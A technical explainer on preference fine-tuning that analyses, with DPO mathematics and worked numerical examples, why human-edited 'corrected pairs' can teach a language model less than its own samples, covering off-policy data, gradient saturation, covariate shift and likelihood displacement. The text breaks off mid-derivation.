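# Why human-corrected outputs can hurt preference fine-tuning

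## What is a corrected pair, and what makes it off-policy?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in the training of a language model in which the data consist of prompts with two answers each, one marked better and the other marked worse. Training moves the model towards the better answers and away from the worse ones. One way to obtain a better answer is to have a person repair the worse one. Suppose that a model that describes photographs receives a picture of a dog in a living room and produces: "A black dog is watching television. There are also two people in the room." The picture shows no people, so an annotator changes the second sentence to "There is nobody else in the room." The annotator's version becomes the *chosen* answer and the model's original becomes the *rejected* answer. Together with the prompt they form a preference pair, and because the chosen answer came about by editing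 the rejected one, it is a *corrected pair*. (The sentence about two people follows a model output that Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, reproduce; the correction is an illustration.)

Training on pairs like this one sometimes achieves little, even though the lesson is direct. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that the outcome depends largely on whether the pairs contain answers the model itself was likely to produce, which an expert's correction often is not. Understanding why this matters requires the mathematics of the training method.

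### How the training works

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$. A model viewed as a probability distribution over answers is called a *policy*. The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

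The simplest way to use a correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of a given answer token by token. Its loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. SFT on a correction uses the annotator's text and throws the model's original away. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, who work on machine translation, object to the waste: the edit also records a judgment about what was wrong with the original, and SFT makes no use of it.

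Preference methods do use it. They start from a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good an answer is, and from a model of how people choose between two answers. In the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a coin toss, and a large difference gives near certainty. Training then seeks a policy that earns high reward without straying far from where it began:

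$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the data $\mathcal{D}$ and over answers that the policy itself generates. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model at the start of preference training, usually after a round of SFT. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

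$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree. It grows large when $P$ puts real weight on answers to which $Q$ gives almost none. Here $P$ is the policy in training and $Q$ is the reference, so the penalty falls on probability that the new policy gives to answers the old one hardly ever produced.

This objective has an exact solution, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method:

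$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

For each prompt $x$, the constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference policy with every answer reweighted by its reward. At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds over another by $e^2$, about 7.4.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs this formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it makes $r(x,y)$ equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under $\pi^*$ and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but the probabilities of the two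 answers under two policies. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

for the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training. The *margin* is the difference between the two changes, scaled by $\beta$:

$$m = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big].$$ The DPO loss is then $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(m)]$, averaged over the pairs in the data. Trainers need neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training, which explains much of the method's popularity.

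The gradient, the direction in which each step changes the parameters, shows what the loss does to a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each training step moves against this gradient. The large bracket contains an SFT step towards the chosen answer minus an SFT step towards the rejected one. The weight in front of it is between 0 and 1, and Lambert labels it "how wrong" in *Lecture 6* of his course on learning from human feedback. When the policy has moved in the wrong direction on a pair, so that $m = -2$, the weight is about 0.88. At $m = 2$ it is 0.12, and at $m = 4$ it is under 0.02, so the pair contributes almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model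 degenerate.

The weight depends only on how much the two probabilities have changed since the start of training, not on their level, which is important for corrections. Before the first step, the policy equals the reference, so the margin is zero and the weight is exactly 0.5 for every pair, whether the chosen answer is one the model often gives or one it would never give. The margin also doesn't determine whether either probability rises or falls. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 requires the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities to grow by 20. The loss is the same whether the chosen answer rises by 10 and the rejected one falls by 10, or the chosen answer falls by 10 and the rejected one falls by 30.

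The two answers in a corrected pair also overlap. Everything before the first edit is identical in both, so its terms cancel out of the margin and the gradient. In the example, the sentence about the black dog contributes nothing, and the gradient comes entirely from the words after "There", which are "is nobody else in the room" in one answer and "are also two people in the room" in the other. Berger and colleagues likewise observe that when two translations share a long beginning, the remaining tokens must account for the entire gap between the translations. If the annotator changes nothing, the margin stays at zero throughout and the pair contributes nothing to DPO training, whereas SFT still trains the model to reproduce the approved answer.

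### Two ways of making a pair

In the standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference policy independently generates two answers to the same prompt, and a person then picks the better one, which adds one bit of information and no text. As Berger and colleagues point out, a correction reverses this order. The editor starts with one answer, intends to improve it, and then produces the better one. In the notation of Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, the model draws $y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$, and the user then draws an edited version $y' \sim q(\cdot \mid x, y)$. Only $y$ comes from the model, while $y'$ depends on $q$, the distribution that describes how the user edits, which is unknown.

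This reversal conflicts slightly with the theory, because Bradley–Terry describes a noisy judge who may choose the slightly worse of two similar answers, while in a corrected pair the edited version always wins. Misra and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry form still follows under an assumption about editors: for any two answers, the probability of editing the first into the second, divided by the probability of the reverse edit, must equal the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's under the optimal policy. This seems unrealistic for real people. An annotator who never changes a correct sentence about the dog into a false one has a reverse probability of zero. The equation then holds only if the optimal policy gives the false sentence zero probability, but the formula for $\pi^*$ above never does that to a sentence that the reference policy can produce. The assumption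 may still serve as an approximation. Berger and colleagues instead treated the preferences as deterministic and chose a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, whereas DPO always rewards a wider one.

Trainers have good reasons to use corrected pairs despite these difficulties. The order within the pair is reliable, since the editor set out to make the second text better than the first. Judgments between two finished texts are less reliable. A translation can be more fluent than another but use worse terminology, and Berger and colleagues cite earlier work in which people agreed less when they ranked pairs of translations than when they rated single translations on a five-point scale. Yu and colleagues report that annotators comparing long image descriptions often could not choose the better one overall, because each had its own merits and mistakes.

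A correction also shows where the mistake is. Yu and colleagues divide the differences between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts: the behaviour people really prefer, shallow features that go along with it (such as favourite words), and random variation in wording. Two independent descriptions of the same photograph differ in all three ways, so the model needs many examples to learn which difference explains the preference. A minimal edit changes the wording only at the error. In Yu and colleagues' data, which cover 1,400 prompts, the corrected answers average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects account for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%.

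An editor can also supply content that a judge cannot. If every description the model generates of the dog wrongly mentions two people, a judge comparing two of these descriptions can only pick the less bad one, while an editor can write an accurate one. Yang and colleagues think the main weakness of pairs made from a model's own answers is that both answers may contain the same hallucination (a statement with no basis in the image). Corrections are also often a by-product of work people already do. Translators clean up machine output before publication, and people who use a writing assistant rewrite its drafts for their own purposes.

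However, the way the pair is made guarantees only that the edited text is better than the original. The editor may have left some faults unfixed, as Misra and colleagues' simulated "weak" users do. The edited text may also be worse than what a better model would have written from scratch.

### Several meanings of "off-policy"

The term *off-policy* comes from reinforcement learning and describes where data came from. Data are *on-policy* if the current policy generated them, and they become off-policy as soon as training changes that policy. By this strict standard, almost everything in DPO is off-policy after the first step, including pairs that the reference policy itself generated, because DPO trains on a fixed data set. A fixed data set is usually called *offline*, which is a separate property. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a setting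 online if trainers can collect further preferences during training, and offline if they cannot. Offline data can therefore be on-policy at the start of training, if they consist of the starting model's own answers. Human corrections collected daily during training would be online, even though they come from outside the model.

Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changes a model's sampling probabilities only modestly, so they call an answer on-policy if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) > \epsilon$ for some small threshold $\epsilon$, even if a human wrote it. This is sensible because DPO uses an answer's probability, not its authorship. But probabilities multiply along the text, so an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$. A fixed $\epsilon$ low enough to admit that ordinary answer would also admit very odd short ones. It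 is more useful to compare answers of similar length, or to compare the changed words with the words the model would have put in their place. For example, with invented figures, if the model gives "are" a probability of 0.5 after "There" and gives the editor's "is" 0.001, the corrected sentence is already 500 times less likely at its first changed token.

A third usage concerns a text's ancestry: the answers in the pair descend from a different model. Here too, origin and probability can come apart. Berger and colleagues trained a model called Tower on human corrections of another system's translations from English into German. Before training, the corrections in their test set had an average log-probability of −0.516 under Tower, and the uncorrected machine translations −0.565. Tower gave the human version the higher average probability in 57.8% of the pairs. So the texts came from outside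 on both counts, a foreign system and a human hand, and yet the corrections were on the whole slightly more probable than what they corrected. (How Tower's own translations would have scored is a different question, and these figures leave it open.)

For corrections, it makes most sense to define "off-policy" by both origin and probability. A text is off-policy in the sense that causes trouble when a person or another model wrote it *and* the model being trained would rarely produce it. It is on-policy when that model generated it or could easily have done so. The gap between the texts in the training data and those the model produces is called *distribution shift*. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, already addressed one form of it. When the model that generated a preference dataset is unavailable, they first run SFT on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference policy,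 so that the reference at least resembles the data.

### Off-policy on one side or on both

How much of a corrected pair lies outside the model depends on whose output the editor corrected.

| Kind of pair | Rejected answer | Chosen answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples | the model's own | the model's own | the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues |
| Fresh edit | the model's own | an edit of it | Yu and colleagues; Misra and colleagues |
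| Stale edit | another or older system's | an edit of that | Berger and colleagues |

In a fresh edit, the rejected answer is on-policy because the model being trained wrote it. Yu and colleagues had people correct the answers of Muffin, a model that describes images, and then trained Muffin on the corrected pairs. DPO then lowers the probability of a mistake that Muffin really makes, whatever happens on the chosen side. Whether an answer is on-policy depends on the model being trained as well as the data. When the same group used the same corrections to train a second model, LLaVA, both the chosen and rejected answers were off-policy because LLaVA had written neither.

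In industry, the corrections usually come from an earlier model's outputs, because companies replace their models faster than they can pay for new corrections. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation service at Amazon whose corrections were all made to the outputs of earlier systems. Editors repair a text and seldom rewrite it, so their versions keep much of the old system's vocabulary and sentence structure. In 55.3% of the English–Hindi training segments, the correction was closer to the old system's output, and in only 23.7% was it closer to the new model's. The rejected outputs are then less useful, because training on them makes the old system's errors less likely, and the new model never makes some of those errors. Yang and colleagues raise a similar objection to pairs made by planting errors in a correct answer. They argue that unlearning these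 errors is unlikely to help the model, because they didn't come from it.

Staleness is also a problem of quality, which is easy to confuse with distribution shift. Dhaipule and colleagues define it by comparing the chosen answer with a new answer from the current model on quality dimensions such as accuracy, terminology and style. A data set is stale if, for a good share of its examples, the human correction is better on a few of these dimensions and worse on all the rest. Generating new candidates during training fixes ordinary drift between data and model, but it doesn't fix a correction that the model has already surpassed. Poor results from old edits can therefore arise because the model would rarely produce the target or because the target is no longer worth producing, and these problems need different remedies.

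### What "corrections hurt" can mean

The complaint that corrections hurt a model can refer to any of three comparisons, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Taken literally, "hurt" means that training leaves the model worse than before. Misra and colleagues report such a case. They measured how much a simulated user had to change in the model's answers, relative to their length, so lower is better. In one of their four settings, article summaries for a user who corrected every fault, the model scored 0.95 before DPO on the edits and 1.08 after. DPO improved the model in the other three settings. Harm in this sense would be a reason not to use the corrections, or at least not to use them for DPO.

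A weaker claim is that preference training on corrections helps less than SFT on the same corrections. The fault would then lie in the method, since the model learned more from the same text by copying it. In the summary setting just described, SFT brought the score down to 0.54, so both claims held there. The English–Hindi experiment of Dhaipule and colleagues, which measured the share of translated segments that passed seven quality checks at once, supports only the weaker claim. SFT on the old corrections raised that share by 1.8 percentage points over the starting model, while DPO lowered it by 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1.3 across repeated runs of the trained model. A drop that small doesn't show that DPO damaged the model.

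The remaining claim is that a model learns less from corrected pairs than from pairs of its own answers. This can be true even where corrections improve the model and beat SFT, and it affects a different decision, whether to pay people to write corrections or to judge answers. Testing it requires another group of models, trained with the same method on pairs that the starting model generated. Neither Misra's experiment nor Dhaipule's includes such a group. The tester must also choose whether to compare equal numbers of pairs or equal hours of annotation. The results may differ, because an annotator may be able to judge several pairs in the time it takes to correct one answer.

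## Why might a model fail to learn a correction it would almost never write?

A correction the model would almost never write can be hard to learn for two reasons. First, the training objective keeps the new policy close to the reference policy, which rarely produces the correction. Second, once the editor's text departs from the model's, each later word trains the model in a context it seldom reaches by itself.

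### The support argument

Yang and colleagues start from the KL penalty. If the new policy keeps an answer at some positive probability while its reference probability shrinks towards zero, the divergence grows without limit, so no finite reward could offset the penalty. They conclude that a policy trained with this objective can never learn a chosen answer whose reference probability is near zero.

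The formula for the optimal policy also suggests that a model may fail to learn such a correction. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so a probability of zero stays zero. In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) assume that this factor is bounded and infer that an answer the reference policy rarely generates will still have negligible probability after training, even if it appears in the data as the chosen answer. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state that any policy that minimises the DPO loss gives a training answer zero probability if the reference policy does.

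The DPO loss has no separate KL term that could block an update, so Yang and colleagues also describe how the obstacle would appear during training. At the first step, the pair has a weight of 0.5, and the update raises the correction's probability much as SFT would. As the correction's log-probability rises far above its starting value, the margin becomes large and the weight drops towards zero. Updates from the pair then become very small, which is called *gradient saturation*, while the correction is still too improbable for the model to generate.

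Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method with the same objective as DPO, would never train on the correction, because it trains on answers that the current policy samples and the policy would never sample this one. Yang and colleagues regard the wasted updates as a problem of DPO alone, but PPO avoids them only by leaving the correction out of training.

### A worked example

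As an invented example, suppose the original answer has a log-probability of −20 under the reference policy. An editor replaces five tokens, and each new token is about 3,000 times less likely than the one it replaces. Each replacement lowers the log-probability by 8, so the corrected answer has a log-probability of −60. Let $\beta$ be 0.1.

Training now raises the correction's log-probability by 30, to −30, and leaves the original's where it was. This makes the correction about $10^{13}$ times as likely as before. The margin is 0.1 × 30 = 3, the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05, so the pair now has little effect on training. Yet the model is still $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to produce the original as the correction.

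The correction overtakes the original only when the whole gap of 40 has closed, which requires a margin above 4 and a loss below about 0.018. The last quarter of the gap has to close while the pair's weight shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02.

A pair of the model's own samples behaves differently. Let the chosen one start at −21 and the rejected one at −20. A margin just above 0.1 reverses their order, at which point the weight is still 0.475 and the loss is 0.64. If training took this pair to a margin of 3, the chosen answer would end up about four trillion times as likely as the rejected one. (Part of that would have to come from a fall in the rejected answer, since a log-probability of −21 can rise by at most 21.)

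Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the general rule. Let $c$ be the head start of the rejected answer, meaning its log-probability under the reference policy minus that of the chosen answer. The trained policy makes the chosen answer at least as likely as the rejected one exactly when the loss on the pair is no greater than $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the rule gives these thresholds:

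| Head start $c$ of the rejected answer | Margin at reversal | Loss at reversal | Gradient weight at reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

With a smaller $\beta$, the correction needs a smaller margin to become more likely than the original. At $\beta = 0.01$, the correction in the example does so at a margin of 0.4, where the loss is 0.51. The difficulty therefore depends on the trainer's choice of $\beta$ as well as on the distance between the texts.

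### Is "never" right?

Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite text, however strange, is therefore in the reference policy's support. Common sampling settings discard the least likely tokens during generation, which can leave a rare correction with no chance of appearing. But the DPO loss uses the full probabilities, so the infinite divergence that Yang and colleagues describe exists only in the limit.

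As long as the correction's probability is above zero, the penalty for making it more likely is finite. Raising the correction in the example from $e^{-60}$ to a probability of 1% adds about 0.54 to the divergence, which subtracts about 0.05 units of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. The change is worthwhile only if the correction's reward exceeds that of the average answer by more than about 5.4. This is a large gap, at which a Bradley–Terry judge would choose the correction more than 99 times in 100. For a correction with a probability of $e^{-600}$, the required gap would be about 59, which is larger than any ordinary reward could provide. The support argument therefore describes a penalty that increases with the distance between the texts and comes close to a prohibition only when they are very far apart.

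The claim about gradients needs more revision. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains image-describing models on pairs built from the models' own answers, states the strongest version. It considers the chosen answer's implicit reward, $\beta\Delta(y_w)$, which grows with the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the reference model's, and lets the reference model's probability go to zero. It argues that the reward then goes to infinity and the gradient weight to zero, so DPO would ignore the examples from which the model had most to learn.

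This calculation lowers the reference model's probability for the answer but leaves the policy's unchanged, even though the two start out equal. The implicit reward therefore begins at 0 and the weight at the usual 0.5, however improbable the answer is. The ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's can become enormous only if training has already made the answer far more likely, in which case the model has learned a good deal of it.

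Yang and colleagues start from 0.5 but say the weight collapses after a single step, which is implausible at usual settings. In the example, the weight fell to 0.05 only after a rise by a factor of $10^{13}$. They also found that plain DPO barely changed the average log-probability of revised answers, which fits poorly with a large implicit reward on the chosen side, although an average over all tokens could hide a steep rise in a few.

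A model may learn what a correction teaches without learning to reproduce its wording. The support argument treats each answer as a separate entry in a table, but a language model's answers share parameters. Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single preference pair and looked at other answers to the same prompt. The probability of an unrelated answer hardly changed, but an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. A correction in unusual words might similarly raise the probability of a paraphrase that the model would readily produce. The model doesn't need to reproduce the annotator's sentence about the dog's living room, as long as it stops inventing people.

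Yu, Xu and colleagues also derive that if a false token is the model's most likely next word, its lead over any correct token will be at least as large after an off-policy update, so the model will keep choosing it. This result excludes the token on which the update trains. It also doesn't fit a fresh edit, where the rejected answer contains the model's own false token and DPO pushes directly against it. It fits stale edits and planted errors better.

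### When the preference is certain

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same equations. They consider a case where judges always prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. The formula for the optimal policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL constraint therefore restrains the policy less as the preference becomes more certain.

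Chen and colleagues' formula for the ideal outcome shows how fast this happens. If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers the chosen answer, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the example, the first factor on the right is $e^{-40}$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the second is about $e^{22}$, so the correction is $e^{-18}$ times as likely as the original. The two factors cancel when $\alpha$ is just above 0.982, and beyond that point the correction becomes more likely than the original. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the second factor grows without limit and can outweigh any finite initial advantage of the original. Yu, Xu and colleagues' assumption that this factor is bounded then no longer holds.

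Corrected pairs are of this deterministic kind, at least as DPO receives them, because the edited version always wins. The underlying preference may not be certain. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a unanimous population with a single recorded vote, and one editor's change resembles a single vote. But the loss is the same in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the same point about small samples. If people prefer an answer with probability 0.8, three people will all choose it about half the time, and the data will then look deterministic. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also note that a separately trained reward model, which DPO omits, offers some protection because in practice it underfits and never assigns infinite rewards.

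On this analysis, DPO on corrected pairs has too little restraint at its optimum, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the KL penalty prevents the model from learning the correction. But the result fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. That ratio can be infinite while the correction remains rare, provided that the original becomes rarer still. In the two-answer setting of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, probability that leaves one answer must go to the other, whereas in a language model it can go to countless other texts. Kim and colleagues show that scaling down the probabilities of all the training answers to a prompt by a common factor, and distributing the remainder over other texts in any way, leaves the DPO loss unchanged. This freedom permits likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer itself becomes less probable.

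Identity preference optimization (IPO), the remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, restores the restraint, so much of the support argument applies again. IPO sets a finite target for how much the correction's log-probability should rise relative to the original's. When the correction is certain to be preferred, that target is $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 units at $\beta = 0.1$. The correction in the example starts 40 units below the original and would stop 35 units below it. To make the correction more likely than the original, a trainer would have to set $\beta$ below 0.0125.

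The support argument holds only in a weaker form, in which the correction starts so far behind the original that training ends before it catches up. The correction gets the same initial push as any other chosen answer, but the push weakens as it gains on the original, however far behind it still is. With unlimited training on preferences that are certain, the correction would overtake the original. Real training stops long before that, often deliberately, because early stopping is a standard defence against the overfitting that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe.

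SFT does not saturate in this way. Its gradient on a token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it stays large until the token becomes likely. Saturation is therefore a reason to expect SFT to teach a distant correction better than DPO does, and DPO to do better with the model's own samples. It does not explain why training would make a model worse.

### How often DPO reverses an order

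Chen and colleagues examined how close training comes to the theoretical optimum in practice. They trained three models with DPO (GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B), three times each, on a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They tracked whether each model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in a sample of 1,000 training pairs. For Pythia, they report that the loss fell steadily and the margins grew. Yet at the point of lowest validation loss, where a careful trainer would stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ordered wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already in the right order. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose substantially only far into overfitting.

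Models that others had trained and released show a similar shortfall. On a dataset with several judgments per pair, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of pairs each model would have ordered correctly under perfect optimisation, over a range of $\beta$ values. The median was 99%, but Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B ordered only 42% correctly. Length accounts for some of the deficit, because people often choose the longer answer and longer texts have lower total probabilities. After averaging over length, the two models reached 54% and 53%, still close to chance. SFT on the chosen answers beforehand didn't help much, which Chen and colleagues find unsurprising because SFT gives the model no information about which of two answers is worse.

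These experiments support the arithmetic of the example, but they didn't involve corrections. Both sides of each training pair were complete answers generated by another developer's models, not by Pythia. No run used Pythia's own samples for comparison, and all runs used the same dataset. The theorem still applies to corrections because it holds for any pair. The head start $c$ has to be measured for real edits, and it need not be large. Before any preference training, Berger and colleagues' translation model, Tower, assigned the human correction the higher average probability in more than half of the pairs.

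Reversing the model's order for a pair doesn't always improve its answers, either. Chen and colleagues compared Pythia's share of correctly ordered pairs with its *win rate*, which is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to those of a baseline. Early in training the two rose together. As the model moved farther from the reference policy, it ordered more pairs correctly but its win rate declined. The same thing happened when they weakened the reference term in the loss, which makes orders easier to reverse. They suspect that forcing the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pre-training. If they are right, a trainer can't make distant corrections useful just by lowering $\beta$ or training for longer.

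### Words that follow the first edit

A model chooses each token based on the *prefix*, which is the prompt plus everything written so far. Training on the correction "There is nobody else in the room" raises the probability of "else" after "There is nobody". But the model would have continued "There" with "are", so it would almost never reach a prefix where that training helps.

Researchers in *imitation learning*, where a learner copies an expert's actions, have long studied this problem, which they call covariate shift. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested their ideas on tasks such as steering a car in a racing game. The usual method trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert encountered. But the learner's own actions determine which situations it meets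 next. After one mistake, the car may be at the edge of the road, where the expert never drove, and the learner is then likely to make another.

Suppose that the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations, and that the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. One factor of $T$ reflects the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other reflects the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra loss does grow with the square of $T$. In an example they cite from Kääriäinen, a predictor trains with the previous correct output as its input and must later rely on its own outputs. With an error rate of 0.001 and a length of 100, the expected number of mistakes in that example is about 4.7,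 compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

For a language model, the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token. In the numerical example, the model chooses the editor's first new token about once for every 3,000 times it chooses its own. The other four new tokens train it on prefixes that contain this first token, which the model would rarely reach by itself. Words the editor left unchanged after the first edit also affect the margin, because they follow different prefixes in the two answers, so their probabilities differ and no longer cancel.

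In DPO, covariate shift and saturation reinforce each other because the margin adds up the changes over all tokens and a single weight applies to the whole pair. Suppose the rise of 30 came entirely from the last four new tokens, which together have at least 32 to gain. The margin would still be 3 and the weight 0.05, but the probability of the first edited word would not have changed. The model would still take its old path 3,000 times out of 3,001, and the gains on later tokens would already have removed most of the training signal for changing that. SFT on the same correction also trains on prefixes that the model rarely reaches, but its loss has a separate term for each token, so progress on later words doesn't directly weaken the training signal on the first one.

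The analogy with imitation learning has limits. The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and a model trained on a great deal of ordinary text is better prepared for an unfamiliar prefix than a driving program is for the edge of the road. A fresh edit also differs from a pure demonstration because the model wrote everything before the first change. The first edited token therefore shows what the expert would have done in a situation the model reached on its own.

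Ross and colleagues recommend collecting this kind of data with a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on these examples together with all the earlier ones. The new learner then repeats the cycle. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, the extra loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, $T$, instead of $T^2$. A fresh edit provides one DAgger example per answer, at the first change, and then continues along the expert's path. In DAgger, the expert would also show what to write after the mistaken words "There are also two people". The editor deletes those words, so the correction contains no example of how to recover once the model has written them.

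## What can the model learn in place of the correction?

Saturation does not explain why training can leave a model worse than before. DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers, so a model can reduce the loss by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one drops more. The lost probability then moves to texts outside the pair. The model can also learn a feature that distinguishes editors' texts from its own, such as length or vocabulary, instead of what made the correction better.

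*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the chosen answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. The paper describes it as benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. A shift from the editor's sentence about the empty living room to a paraphrase does no harm, but a shift to a new sentence with three invented people in it makes the model worse.

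### A lightly edited pair, token by token

Suppose the model writes "The dog is black and sits by the door", and an editor changes "black" to "brown". The shared opening, "The dog is", cancels out, as it does in any corrected pair.

At the edited word, the prefix is still the same but the words differ. The model's softmax function computes the token probabilities $p$ from scores called logits. To make a token more likely, a training step raises its logit by an amount proportional to one minus its probability and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. In vector form this direction is $e_v - p$, where $e_v$ has a 1 in the place of token $v$ and zeros elsewhere. DPO adds this push for "brown" and subtracts it for "black":

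$$(e_{\text{brown}} - p) - (e_{\text{black}} - p) = e_{\text{brown}} - e_{\text{black}}.$$

The terms in $p$ cancel, so the logit for "brown" rises, the logit for "black" falls, and the other logits don't change. If training could adjust the logits at this position freely, the corrected word would always become more likely.

The words "and sits by the door" appear in both answers but follow different prefixes. DPO raises "and" after "brown" and lowers it after "black". Because the two prefixes are nearly identical, the network's internal values are much the same for both, and a push in one context carries over to the other. In the extreme case, a single set of logits serves both contexts, and the net push on "and" is its probability after "black" minus its probability after "brown". If those probabilities were 0.7 and 0.8, the push would be −0.1, and training would lower the score of a word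 that the editor approved. The edited word may gain while the many copied words after it each lose a little, so the correction as a whole can become less likely.

According to Razin and colleagues, *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) had already suggested that pairs with a small edit distance (few changes needed to turn one text into the other) cause displacement. By the arithmetic above, the copied words lose probability only where the model gives them a higher probability after the editor's word than after its own. An odd word choice by the editor tends to make the continuation harder to predict, so the copied words gain probability instead. By this reasoning, the risk comes from edits that sound natural.

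Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive a condition for whole answers. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. To first order, one DPO step on the pair changes the probability of the chosen answer in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l .$$

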